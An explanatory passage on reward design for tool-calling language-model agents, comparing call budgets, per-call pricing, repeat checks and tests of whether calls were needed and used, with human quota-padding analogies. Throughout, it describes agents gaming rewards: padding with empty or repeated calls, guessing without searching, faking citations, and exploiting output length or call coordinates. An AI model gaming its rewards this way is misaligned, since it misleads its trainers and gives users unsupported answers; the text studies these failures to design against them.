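Moldon and colleagues identified more than 1,600 developers who had set themselves the challenge of coding for 100 days in a row, using a copied template. Many reached 100 days but stopped before 105. Incentive theory predicts this bunching at a quota, and it appeared even though the developers weren't paid for reaching the quota. It also continued after the counters had gone. Ho and colleagues cite *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (2010) for evidence that many crowdworkers also aim for round sums of money,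 such as multiples of 5 cents.

### Deadlines and free T-shirts

A quota with a deadline can change when people work as well as how much they do. Moldon and colleagues describe earlier research on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that gives badges for reaching set amounts of activity. Users changed their behaviour significantly when they were close to a badge and returned to their old habits soon afterwards.

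Economists have found the same pattern in paid jobs. In a 1990 study, Beth Asch found that US Navy recruiters signed up more people as the deadline for a prize approached, and fewer once they had won. In a 1998 study of American companies, Paul Oyer found that sales tended to be higher at the end of a company's financial year and lower at the start of the next. Annual quotas and bonuses can explain this, since they give salespeople a reason to hurry a deal through before the deadline, or to save it for next year if they have already met their target or can't meet it. Oyer's evidence is less direct than a record of individual quotas would be, because company sales don't show what each salesperson did.

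Shifting work in time isn't padding either, since a recruit who signs up in June instead of July is still a real recruit. But measuring a quota's effect only in the weeks before the deadline can overstate it, because some of the apparent gain is work that would otherwise have been done in the following weeks.

Hacktoberfest is a clearer case of padding. DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company, runs this annual event to encourage people to contribute to free software. In 2020 it offered a T-shirt to people who submitted four pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Maintainers, the people who look after these projects, soon received many trivial proposals, such as adding an extra word to a project's description. Each proposal took its submitter only a minute to write, but a maintainer had to read and reject it.

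DigitalOcean changed the rules within days. The target remained four pull requests, but a maintainer now had to accept each one, and only projects whose maintainers had chosen to take part counted. Counting accepted pull requests instead of submitted ones made the unit more like the completed puzzle in Mason and Watts's experiment. The evidence here is mostly maintainers' complaints, which show that the padding happened and was a nuisance but don't measure what share of the extra activity was useless.

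### What carries over to trained agents

People and trained agents both respond to where a threshold is set and which actions count towards it. A trivial pull request takes less work than a substantial one for the same credit, and a repeated search takes less than a well-chosen one. The incentive to do the easier one comes from how credit is awarded, so it doesn't depend on human psychology.

People can find the easiest way to meet a quota much faster than an agent in training, though. Anyone who read the Hacktoberfest rules could see at once that four tiny changes were enough, and could tell others. An agent first has to hit on padding by chance, but once training has reinforced it, padding can appear in every later rollout. People vary widely, and more than half of the proofreaders who could have earned a dollar for good work didn't earn it.

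Hiding the threshold is also likely to work less well on agents. Ho and colleagues' workers did the task once and had to guess how many typos would make up 25% of those other people found. An agent makes thousands of attempts, so it can gradually learn a fixed threshold from its rewards. A designer would have to keep changing the threshold or compare each attempt with others, as with the percentage target.

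A small bonus may have little effect on people, but GRPO can magnify even a tiny one when training an agent. The proofreaders hardly reacted to 5 cents, and a very small payment can even make people do worse. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which students answered fewer IQ-test questions correctly for a tiny bonus than for none, perhaps because the money made them care less about doing well. Evidence that people ignore small rewards is therefore no reason to think a small activity bonus is safe for an agent.

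Unnecessary tasks also take time and tire people, which limits how much padding they will do for a T-shirt. An agent may lose nothing by making extra calls.

Fear of being caught restrains people, and training has no ready equivalent. The risk to their pay and approval ratings seems to have kept the proofreaders looking for typos that no rule required them to find. A rollout normally gets its own score and doesn't affect how the next one is judged, so a designer who wants an agent to avoid empty calls has to make the reward discourage them.

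Finally, people care whether their work is useful. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) tested this with 2,471 people from the United States and India who could label images for pay. The experimenters gave some a meaningful reason for the work, gave others no context, and told a third group that their labels would be discarded.

| What workers were told | Labelled at least five images | Quality score (out of 1) | Average hourly wage |
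|---|---|---|---|
| Labels would be discarded | 34.3% | 0.883 | $1.49 |
| Nothing | 37.1% | 0.904 | $1.41 |
| The work had a meaningful purpose | 45.6% | 0.930 | $1.34 |

People who thought the work mattered did more of it and did it better, for less money per hour. The quality scores include only people who labelled at least one image, so part of the difference may reflect who chose to start. Even the group whose labels would be thrown away worked fairly carefully, which their payment rule didn't require. A language model may have picked up similar habits from human writing, but reinforcement learning will weaken them if empty calls get more reward.

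## Charging for excess: prices, budgets and repeat checks

One remedy for padding is to penalize surplus actions more heavily. F1 rewards do this indirectly. If a task needs 4 calls and the agent makes them all, it scores 1 with no surplus calls, 0.8 with 2 and 0.5 with 8. Other designs set the penalty separately, so the designer can decide how much surplus to tolerate. These three correct attempts show how the designs differ.

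### A budget with slack

*Synthesize and Reward* gives each task a call budget slightly larger than its reference solution. If the reference solution has *n* calls and the agent makes *m*, the budget *B* and the penalty are

$$B = n + \lceil \beta n \rceil, \qquad R_{\text{eff}} = -\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\; m-B)}{B}.$$

Both α and β are 0.5, so a task that needs 4 calls has a budget of 6. The attempts with 4 and 6 calls get no penalty, and the attempt with 12 calls gets a penalty of −0.5. The slack leaves room for calls that gather information, and it grows with the length of the task.

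The penalty has a weight of only 0.15 in the total reward, so each call over this budget lowers the reward by 0.0125, while missing one of the four needed steps lowers it by 0.125. Once an agent has used up its budget, another valid call to a suitable tool therefore raises its expected reward if the call has more than a 10% chance of completing a missing step. Under an F1 reward, an agent that had completed three of the four steps in six calls would need more than a 30% chance.

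GRPO magnifies this small penalty when the attempts are otherwise equal. The 12-call attempt gets an advantage of −1.41, and the other two get +0.71 each. Training then discourages going over the budget but doesn't favour 4 calls over 6, so an agent can pad up to the budget without being penalised.

The developers retrained a four-billion-parameter model without the penalty, and again with the penalty but no slack:

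| Version | Multi-turn tool calls | Customer service | General tool skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty without slack | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

On two of the three tests, a penalty without slack was worse than no penalty. The paper attributes a gain of about nine points across the three tests to the penalty, but its results show that about nine points were lost when only the slack was removed. Removing the whole penalty lowered the result by about six points.

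These differences may be partly noise. When the developers used a different model to generate the training data, the first score fell from 29.0 to 22.6, almost as much as it did without slack. They also don't report call counts for the three versions, so the scores don't show how much padding the penalty prevented.

The budget requires a known number of calls for every training task. The developers had a larger model work through tasks on 20 simulated services, such as a bank and a calendar, and used its calls as the reference. This is practical when a task has a fairly standard solution. An open research question has no such count, and even a task with a clear answer may have good solutions of very different lengths.

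### Pricing calls against the shortest success

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, avoid the need for a reference solution by using the agent's own attempts. Their GRPO version records the fewest calls, *n*, in any correct attempt at the same question. A correct attempt with *m* calls then earns

$$r = \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi m}{m+n}\right),$$

which is a simplified form of their formula. A wrong answer earns nothing. If the shortest correct attempt has 4 calls, the attempts with 4, 6 and 12 calls earn 1, 0.95 and 0.71.

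When Wang and colleagues added the tool score to the correctness score instead of multiplying the two, the model learned to increase its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right.

The record can also reward luck. If one attempt guesses the answer without any calls, *n* becomes zero and the formula changes to

$$r = \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi m}{2m+c}\right),$$

where *c* is the maximum number of calls. With a maximum of 12, the same three attempts now earn only 0.81, 0.71 and 0.50, and a correct guess earns 1. Guessing has the higher expected reward if it is right more than 81% as often as a four-call search. For example, an agent that would be right 60% of the time with four calls and 50% by guessing does slightly better by guessing, at a cost of ten points of accuracy. Wang and colleagues carry the record over from one pass through the data to the next, so a single lucky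 guess can affect the rest of training.

Their PPO version uses the second formula for every question, because PPO doesn't compare attempts at the same question. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it reduced searches on a set of simple factual questions from 3.28 to 1.04, while accuracy went from 44.9% to 44.6%. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several pages, searches fell from 3.74 to 1.46 and accuracy went from 38.0% to 38.3%. A smaller model's accuracy on the simple questions fell from 40.3% to 35.5%. Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the agent to make every search count, so the charge may not explain the whole reduction.

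One example shows two ways to save calls. When asked whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers, the agent trained without a penalty for calls searched three times. Of the agents trained with the penalty, the PPO version put both names into one search, and the GRPO version answered from memory. All three answers were right, but relying on memory is riskier for less famous composers.

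Wang and colleagues first reported up to 73.1% fewer calls, a result from the GRPO version. The later abstract of *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently* gives 68.3%, which matches the PPO version, and reports that accuracy held up especially well in larger models.

### Fixing the price before training

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, set each task's reference budget before training, so the agent's own guesses can't lower it. To decide what to charge for, they had a language model examine 221 attempts at GAIA, a test of questions that need many steps and several tools. It judged 68% of the calls removable. The 183 attempts with at least one removable call had three kinds of problem, often together:

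| Problem | Share of attempts affected | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that add no useful information | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated calls | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| A useful clue that the agent never follows up | 41.5% | 73.7% |

The judge reviewed each attempt after it was finished, so its count of removable calls probably includes some reasonable searches that found nothing. Its ranking of the problems is still useful for setting penalties, because the most common problem was the least associated with wrong answers, and counting calls alone misses much of the harm from the other two problems.

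Ye and colleagues therefore charge double for exact repeats and add a charge for missing evidence. The total cost of an attempt is

$$u = \frac{m + \text{repeats}}{B} + (1-E),$$

where *B* is the reference budget and *E* is the share of the needed evidence that the agent has found. A correct answer earns

$$1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big).$$

A wrong answer earns partial credit for the evidence found, but always less than a correct one.

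The value of γ sets the price of a call. It depends on a tag in the prompt that asks for low or high effort, and training mixes the two. At the reference budget, a call costs about 2.25 times as much at low effort as at high effort. A user can therefore choose between a cheaper and a more thorough agent without retraining the model. With a budget of 4 and all the evidence found, the three attempts earn:

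| Calls | Low effort, no repeats | High effort, no repeats | Low effort, surplus calls are repeats | High effort, surplus calls are repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Guessing is less attractive than under OTC. An agent that answers correctly without any calls has found no evidence, so its cost is 1 and it earns 1, the same as the correct four-call attempt. A wrong guess earns nothing, whereas a wrong answer after a partly successful search earns some credit. Guessing therefore doesn't earn more than the four-call search unless it is more likely to be right.

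On GAIA, the trained models made far fewer calls than the untrained ones and were usually more accurate:

| Model | Untrained | OTC | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion parameters | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
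| 27 billion parameters | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

For the nine-billion-parameter model at low effort, more than half of the reduction in calls came from attempts that would otherwise have reached the limit of 20 calls, and almost all of those had ended in wrong answers. Calls also fell by 57.5% on 37 questions that the model always answered correctly both before training and at low effort afterwards.

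### A floor that is not a quota

Any penalty for calls risks teaching an agent to make none. If every attempt in a group makes no calls and fails, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Ye and colleagues address this with what they call a floor, adding an earlier successful attempt from the training data to each group of eight new ones.

Suppose the earlier attempt used 10 calls on the task with a budget of 4. At the standard price, which is between the low and high settings, its reward is about 0.55. If the eight new attempts all fail without making a call, the earlier attempt gets an advantage of about +2.83 and each failure gets −0.35. Training moves the agent towards the successful attempt. If the new attempts succeed with 4 calls each, each gets a reward of 1 and the earlier attempt's reward is below the average. The method sets the earlier attempt's negative advantage to zero, so that attempt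 has no direct effect on the update.

The floor supplies a successful example when the agent has none of its own. It gives no credit for the number of calls, whereas a quota of 10 would reward the agent for reaching 10 calls even if the last six were empty. With the floor, a correct answer still earns a higher reward if it takes fewer calls.

The problem it addresses occurred when Ye and colleagues trained their 27-billion-parameter model with their own implementation of OTC. The average fell to 0.01 calls per attempt after step 300. The OTC results in the table come from before this collapse. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, the OTC agent again stopped calling tools and its success rate in training fell, while the CARE-PO agent levelled off at about three calls. This doesn't prove that the floor made the difference, because CARE-PO also uses a fixed budget and penalizes missing evidence,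 and Ye and colleagues didn't test it without the floor. When they tested it without the penalty for missing evidence, the nine-billion-parameter model's calls at low effort rose from 3.4 to 4.0, but only attempts with wrong answers used more calls, and the success rate stayed about the same.

CARE-PO also needs more advance information than the other rules. Each training task must come with a successful attempt, an answer that a program can check, a call budget and a list of needed evidence. A language model estimates the budget and the list from the successful attempt. Of about 64,000 candidate tasks, only 1,825 passed all the checks, some of which excluded tasks with too little room to reduce calls. Ye and colleagues leave for future work tasks whose success can't be judged by a single criterion.

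### Penalties that can never add reward

A check for repeats can work without any estimate of how many calls a task needs. The coding agent in *Lean4AgenticRL* writes a plan and then earns rewards for completing its stages, some of which a language model judges. To stop the agent from faking its fix-and-retest attempts by rerunning one test, the developers add a separate check on every step. It flags, among other things:

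- the third run of the same command in a row
- a repeated command within a stage when the agent has changed nothing in between
- a command that does nothing or only prints fixed text
- a turn before the last one in which the agent takes no action

A flagged step gets −1 and any other step gets 0, so an agent can lose reward by failing the check but can't gain any by taking more steps that pass it. Giving acceptable steps +1 would create a new per-action bonus. If those scores were added up, the attempt with 4 useful calls would earn 4, and an attempt that also read 8 different irrelevant files would earn 12. Under the penalty-only rule, both earn 0. If the 8 surplus calls were instead reruns of an unchanged test, the longer attempt would earn −8.

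The total reward preserves this asymmetry. In an attempt that solves the task, a step in a completed stage normally gets 1.5, but a flagged step gets −1. A step that already has a reward of −1.2 keeps it, so a flag never raises a step's reward. But the check applies only when none of the attempts in a group solve the task or at least 75% do. In other groups, training uses only the outcome, and repeats bring no penalty.

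The developers tested the check by training a nine-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without it. The model solved 56.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of realistic programming tasks, when trained with the check and 49.4% when trained without it. The version with the check almost never repeated commands, while the version without it repeated them 66.8% more often than before training and made 18.7% more calls than the version with the check. Each figure appears to come from a single training run.

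The check can also penalise sensible behaviour. An agent waiting for a server to start, or checking whether a test fails at random, may have good reason to run the same command twice without changing anything. An agent could also disguise a repeat. Cheng and colleagues trained a mathematics model that learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed. The check can't replace a price or a budget, because eight different but useless calls would pass it.

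### Do charges make agents worse at hard tasks?

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that a uniform charge can discourage tool use on exactly the questions where the model needs help. An agent might then guess, skip checks or give up early. Results on difficult tests show that this can happen, but not that it always does:

| Rule and model | Test | Without the charge | With the charge |
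|---|---|---|---|
| OTC with PPO, 7 billion | Bamboogle | 37.5%, 3.6 calls | 39.1%, 1.8 calls |
| OTC with GRPO, 7 billion | Bamboogle | 37.5%, 3.6 calls | 25.0%, 0.8 calls |
| OTC with GRPO, 1.5 billion | AIME 2024 | 26.7%, 2.0 calls | 20.0%, 0.6 calls |
| Chen and colleagues, 7 billion | MuSiQue | 17.5%, 3.1 calls | 22.0%, 2.5 calls |
| Chen and colleagues, 7 billion | AIME 2024 | 23.3%, 0.9 calls | 30.0%, 1.0 call |

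Bamboogle and MuSiQue ask questions that combine several facts, and AIME is a mathematics competition. The AIME results are weak evidence because the test has 30 problems and each difference is only two problems. Wang and colleagues used only 64 Bamboogle questions. In both Bamboogle rows, the agent without a charge was trained with PPO, so the difference in the second row also reflects a change of training method.

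Still, the two Bamboogle results suggest that accuracy suffers when an agent makes too few searches to find the facts a question requires. Bamboogle questions require two facts, and accuracy held up when the agent averaged almost two searches but fell by a third when it averaged less than one. Similarly, Ye and colleagues found that their larger OTC model, before its collapse, averaged 0.42 calls on Bamboogle and answered 45.6% of the questions, compared with 72.0% for CARE-PO at low effort.

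CARE-PO's own results also support the objection in one case. The 9-billion-parameter model became less accurate on all four tests whose questions require combining facts. On one of them, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and 70.4% at high effort. The 4- and 27-billion-parameter models had no significant losses. Ye and colleagues point out that most of these questions need only two steps, so there was little surplus to remove. They also note that training cut the 9-billion-parameter model's calls the most.

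Longer runs of searches often contain more that can be cut without losing accuracy. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) raised the number of searches allowed to OpenAI's o4-mini from zero to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions improved most with the first search, peaked at around seven and then levelled off. On unanswerable questions, it became steadily worse at declining to answer. A charge that reduces 15 searches to seven may therefore leave accuracy intact, but one that eliminates an agent's only search can lower it considerably.

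In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), agents that reasoned longer and made fewer tool calls performed better, and over 70% of their calls succeeded. This counts against the idea that fewer calls must mean worse answers. But the comparison is between agents with different habits, so it doesn't show how penalizing calls would affect a given agent's performance.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to charge less on difficult questions. They multiply the reward for a correct attempt by

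$$d + (1-d)\,e^{-(m-n)},$$

where *d* is the share of attempts that fail and *n* is again the fewest calls in a correct attempt. They also forbid tool use in at least two of every 16 attempts, to find out whether the model can answer without help.

If the four-call task is one the model can't solve without tools, those two attempts fail. If the other 14 succeed, *d* is 0.125, and correct attempts with 4, 6 and 12 calls earn 1, 0.24 and 0.13. If only four of the 16 succeed, those call counts earn 1, 0.78 and 0.75. The penalty for the same surplus calls is much smaller when the agent fails more often.

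Removing this charge from their seven-billion-parameter agent raised its searches on HotpotQA from 2.0 to 3.5 per question and lowered its accuracy from 42.5% to 39.0%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, calls hardly changed and accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.6%. The charge therefore improved accuracy on both, but Chen and colleagues also found that too large a charge reduced it, so even a charge scaled by difficulty needs a carefully chosen size.

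*AdaTIR* (2026) also adjusts its penalty to difficulty. It raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 6.6 percentage points while cutting calls by 44.4%. However, its agents could make only one call per problem, so these results are weak evidence about long tasks.

These methods need no reference solution, but they do require a way to tell which attempts are correct. For a long report without an answer key, a designer would have to rely on a judge's score, and an agent could save calls by skipping checks that don't affect that score. Even on GAIA, where answers are checkable, 21% of the calls that CARE-PO removed from the nine-billion-parameter model at low effort were necessary, according to the judge. The model's success rate hardly changed, but a success rate can stay steady despite lost checks if other improvements, such as fewer endless loops, make up for them.

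## Rewarding an action only if it was needed and used

A penalty for each tool call discourages useful calls as much as useless ones. Some designers therefore try to measure what each call contributed instead of counting calls. They ask whether the agent needed the call, meaning it would have done worse without it, and whether the agent used the result, meaning a different result would have changed its answer.

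A call can pass one of these tests and fail the other. An agent that looks up a date it already knows doesn't need the search, but it might still use the result and copy a wrong date from the page. Another agent might answer better after zooming in on even the wrong part of an image, because receiving a second image prompts it to commit to an answer. This agent needs to make a call but doesn't use what the call returns.

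### Comparing attempts with and without a tool

The simplest test of need is to let a model try the same question with and without the tool. Suppose it makes four attempts each way and gets three right with the tool and one right without it. The measured benefit is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. With so few attempts, luck alone can produce a difference this large. If the tool made no difference and every attempt had an even chance of success, a benefit of 0.5 or more would still appear on about 14% of questions, and equally large harm on another 14%.

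Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *AdaTooler-V*, used sixteen attempts per question to train a seven-billion-parameter model that can crop images and select parts of videos. Before training, a 72-billion-parameter model tried each question eight times with tools and eight times without. The difference in accuracy, Δ*S*, then sets the tool reward for an attempt with *n* calls:

$$R_{\text{tool}} = \Delta S \cdot \exp\!\left(-2\left(\frac{n-n_{\max}}{n_{\max}}\right)^2\right).$$

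Here *n*<sub>max</sub> is the most calls allowed. The tool reward has a weight of 0.6 and is added to the reward for a correct, well-formatted answer. With a limit of four calls, it adds the following amounts:

| Calls | Tools help (Δ*S* = 0.5) | Tools hurt (Δ*S* = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| 1 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 2 | +0.18 | −0.18 |
| 4 | +0.30 | −0.30 |

On questions where tools help, this is a per-action bonus. The test measures whether the question needs tools but doesn't check whether each call is needed, so if one crop is enough, three more unnecessary crops still add 0.20. The formula also doesn't require a correct answer, so a wrong answer after four calls earns the same 0.30 bonus as a correct one.

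The noise is more serious under GRPO because only the sign of Δ*S* matters among equally correct attempts. A benefit of 0.125, which is one extra correct answer in eight, pushes the model towards more calls as strongly as a benefit of 1. Even if tools raised accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5%, Δ*S* measured from sixteen attempts would have the wrong sign about one time in ten. If tools made no difference and each attempt had an even chance of being correct, the measured benefit would be positive on 40% of questions and negative on another 40%. These errors partly cancel over a large training set, but they still add noise.

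A larger model may also need different calls from the model in training, which might have to zoom in on a detail that the larger model can read without zooming. *AdaVDR* (2026), a method for agents that research questions about videos, bases its training examples on what the trained model itself can do, then rewards calls for their contribution and necessity.

Wang and colleagues' model averaged 69.9% on four tests when trained with the tool reward, compared with 67.6% after ordinary GRPO from the same warm-up. They don't compare how many calls the two models made, so the gain could have come from fewer useless calls or from more useful ones. The average stayed between 68.5% and 69.9% when the weight of the tool reward varied between 0.2 and 0.8, as one would expect if the reward's sign matters more than its size.

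### Testing every call for both

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, test each call separately. (A VLM, or vision-language model, takes images as well as text.) Their agent can crop an image up to six times. From the point just before each crop, they measure the probability the agent assigns to the correct option when it must answer at once, when it receives the crop it asked for, and when it instead receives a random patch of the same size (averaged over three patches).

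Need is the gain over answering at once, and use is the gain over a random patch. Four calls from their model, before reinforcement learning, illustrate the possible combinations:

| Result | Answer at once | Random patch | Real crop | Need | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed and used | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.85 | +0.56 | +0.48 |
| Needed but not used | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.88 | +0.23 | −0.07 |
| Used but not needed | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.00 | +0.21 |
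| Neither | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.18 | −0.78 | −0.39 |

In the first row, the crop shows which side of a dog a shopping cart is on. In the last row, the agent favours the right answer at first, but then it crops the wrong part of a boat, fails to see the man mentioned in the question, and rejects that answer.

The credit for a call, *q*, is the smaller of its two gains. If *q* is above 0.05 and the final answer is correct, the call earns

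$$0.5\,(q-0.05),$$

up to a total of 0.7 per attempt. Every other call costs 0.05. The first call in the table therefore earns 0.215, and each of the others loses 0.05. Six failed calls cost only 0.3, so a correct answer always earns at least 0.7, while a wrong one never earns more than zero. The threshold of 0.05 allows for luck. When Peng and colleagues treated a random patch as if it were the real crop, it passed both tests only about 2.5% of the time.

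They also changed how GRPO handles these payments. It still divides the reward for correctness by the group's standard deviation, but it subtracts the group's mean from the payments for calls without dividing them. An extra failed call therefore lowers an attempt's advantage by exactly 0.05, even in a group where every answer is correct.

They trained the same seven-billion-parameter model under several rewards. The calls in this table come from V\*, a test of small details in large images:

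| Reward | Mean accuracy on seven tests | Calls per question | Calls that fail a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after warm-up) | 65.0% | 2.68 | 88.2% |
| Correct answers only | 68.9% | 1.84 | 82.1% |
| Calls must pass the use test | 69.4% | 1.46 | 71.3% |
| Calls must pass the need test | 71.3% | 1.65 | 65.0% |
| Calls must pass both | 76.1% | 1.78 | 31.4% |
| Both, without the charge | 73.1% | 2.70 | 48.7% |
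| Both, without the bonus | 70.0% | 1.35 | 62.2% |
| Both, with ordinary GRPO division | 64.5% | 0.78 | 62.5% |

Rewarding only correct answers led to almost the same number of calls as the full method, but far fewer of them were useful. About 0.3 calls per question passed both tests, compared with 1.2 under the full method. Removing the penalty raised the number of useful calls slightly, to 1.4, but more than doubled the number of bad ones, from about 0.6 to 1.3. The penalty therefore did the most to limit bad calls, while the bonus increased the number of useful ones.

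The last row gives rare direct evidence of how GRPO affects a reward for activity. With the ordinary division, which magnifies small penalties, the agent made fewer than half as many calls and became less accurate than before reinforcement learning. The two versions also differed in a lower limit on the divisor, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the division.

The share of failed calls is a somewhat circular measure, since the reward trains the agent to improve it. Peng and colleagues therefore also stopped each agent after its first crop and checked its answer. Compared with answering at once, the real crop lowered accuracy on V\* by 1.1 points for the agent trained on correct answers alone and raised it by 6.8 points for the agent trained with the full method. For the second agent, accuracy was also 11.0 points higher with the real crop than with a random patch.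 Two further training runs of the full method gave average accuracies of 75.6% and 76.4%, so chance is unlikely to explain its seven-point lead over the outcome reward.

They also applied the tests to released agents. On V\*, 87% of DeepEyes's calls failed, compared with 41% of Mini-o3's. Zheng and colleagues trained DeepEyes with a gated bonus, while Mini-o3's developers rewarded only correct answers. These figures can't show what the bonus caused, because the agents also differed in their training data. DeepEyes's higher failure rate could be a sign of padding, but it made only 0.91 calls per question, compared with Mini-o3's 2.50, and therefore fewer failed calls per question (about 0.8 compared with 1.0).

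### How a test of use can fail

Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, rewarded use without testing need. When their agent answers correctly after zooming in, they take what it wrote next and compute how probable that text is after the real crop, *P*, and after a different crop, *P′*. In its basic form, the reward is

$$\log\frac{2P}{P+P'}.$$

It is zero if the text is equally likely after either crop, and about 0.41 if the text is three times as likely after the real one.

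The agent found other ways to raise this reward. When all the comparisons were easy, meaning the other crop didn't overlap the real one, the text it wrote after the crop changed in length and repeated more of its earlier text. Length can matter because the practical version of the reward adds up a score for each token. Summing step scores in a similar way led Gao and colleagues' model to write empty steps. Helm and Gurevych reduced the problem by gradually increasing the overlap between the two crops during training.

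Two other base models told the crops apart by the coordinates in the call instead of the picture. Keeping the call the same and replacing only the returned image removed that clue. Peng and colleagues set up their test of use the same way, which also prevents an agent from earning credit for use by writing the answer into the call.

The contrastive reward had only a small and inconsistent advantage over a plain gated bonus. On four ordinary image tests, the agent trained with it averaged 75.4% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for the gated bonus. On an artificial test, in which the agent had to say whether a numbered square in a grid showed a muffin or a chihuahua, the gated bonus did better, at 86.6% compared with 83.7%. A version trained without any tool reached 72.6% on the ordinary tests. By this comparison, about 80% of earlier methods' improvement over the untrained model didn't depend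 on zooming.

The contrastive reward did not depend on whether zooming was needed. When the grid had only one square and the picture already filled the image, the agent trained with this reward scored 87.3% without the zoom tool and 76.0% with it. Helm and Gurevych deliberately left the question of when to zoom for later work, but the result shows that an agent can learn to use what it sees through a tool and still score lower with the tool than without it.

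### Required citations in search agents

Testing whether an agent has used a search result is harder, because a page can influence the agent's reasoning without appearing in the answer. *Proof-of-Use* defines tool-call hacking as getting a high reward for correct answers and well-formed calls when the agent's reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. The paper lists two signs of it: the agent settles on a narrow set of tools, and changing the tools' results doesn't change what the agent writes.

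Its main comparison agent is a version of DeepResearcher, which learns from rewards for correct answers and proper format. This version also had access to a database of linked facts during training. Its tool use grew steadily less varied as training went on, and by the end 94.6% of its calls were web searches and only 3.2% opened a page. This is weak evidence of hacking by itself, since search summaries may often have been enough.

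A more direct test replaced everything a tool returned with the single word "content". In the published example, the comparison agent wrote that it had found the information, then carried on. The agent trained with Proof-of-Use marked the result as unhelpful and planned to try another tool. The paper describes this difference as consistent but doesn't report how often it occurred.

In Proof-of-Use, after every tool result, the agent must begin its reasoning by stating whether the result was helpful and citing the numbered sources it will use. A program gives the step +1 when the format is valid, the cited sources exist, and the agent cites a source if and only if it said the result was helpful. Otherwise it gives −1. The citation reward is the average of these scores, or zero if the agent never calls a tool.

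This is a participation bonus, and an agent can fake the participation. After one search, it can write that the result was helpful, cite any source on the list and answer from memory. It can also write that nothing was helpful and cite no source. The reward is an average, so it doesn't grow with further searches or encourage long runs of empty ones.

Two other rewards make faking less attractive. The experimenters pick one random step in each attempt, change the evidence, and measure how the agent's probability of calling it helpful changes. If the agent cited sources, they replace those with text on an unrelated topic and reward the agent by how much that probability falls, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6. If the agent had called the results unhelpful, they insert a plausible passage that may be false and reward the agent for becoming more likely to call the results helpful.

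This test covers only the agent's verdict on the evidence, not its reasoning or answer. An agent could judge the results' relevance correctly and then ignore them when it answers. The experimenters therefore add a third reward, in which a language model judges how well the cited evidence supports the answer. An agent that answers from memory can still earn this reward if the evidence happens to support its answer.

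As the agent improves, the support reward gives way to a reward for correct answers. Its weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(\tau-\bar c)}},$$

where *c̄* is a running average of correctness, τ is the level at which the two rewards have equal weight, and κ sets how sharp the change is. With τ at 0.5 and κ at 10, for example, the support reward has a weight of 0.88 when 30% of answers are correct and 0.12 when 70% are.

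The citation reward doesn't fade, however. The total is the average of the citation reward, the changed-evidence reward and the answer reward. Late in training, a correct answer without any search earns at most about 0.33. A wrong answer after one search with a valid citation also earns about 0.33, or more if the agent reacts to changed evidence. The rule therefore strongly discourages an agent from answering without a search when it already knows the answer, even though the final stage is meant to focus on correct answers.

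A language model judged the trained agent's answers correct more often than the comparison agent's on all seven question sets, by 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points. On HotpotQA, the scores were 67.2% and 61.7%. On biomedical questions, adding an irrelevant tool lowered the original DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8, but the Proof-of-Use agent's only from 45.6 to 43.9.

The rewards may not fully explain the Proof-of-Use agent's results, because the agent was first trained on worked examples by GPT-5. Training on those examples alone produced a weak agent, which scored 45.5% on HotpotQA, but it could have made the later training more effective. In the ablations, removing the support reward made training unstable and often led to collapse. Replacing the gradual change with a fixed average slowed learning and lowered final performance. Changing the evidence at two steps instead of one improved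 both stability and performance. The ablations compare training curves for overall performance, so they don't show which reward, if any, reduced the number of unused searches.

### Rewarding each needed fact once

Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, reward progress towards the answer. Before training, a stronger model lists the facts each question requires and the tool that should find each one. During training, a second model judges whether each tool call targets a listed fact and whether the agent then picks out that fact from the result.

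Each fact found earns 0.7, and the first call aimed at it earns 0.3. A repeated call for the same fact costs 0.1, and a call that aims at nothing on the list costs 0.3. The sum is divided by the number of facts on the list and then halved. For a question that needs two facts, three attempts that find both would compare as follows:

| Attempt | Sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two calls, one for each fact | 2.0 | 0.50 |
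| The same, with two repeated calls | 1.8 | 0.45 |
| The same, with two calls off the list | 1.4 | 0.35 |

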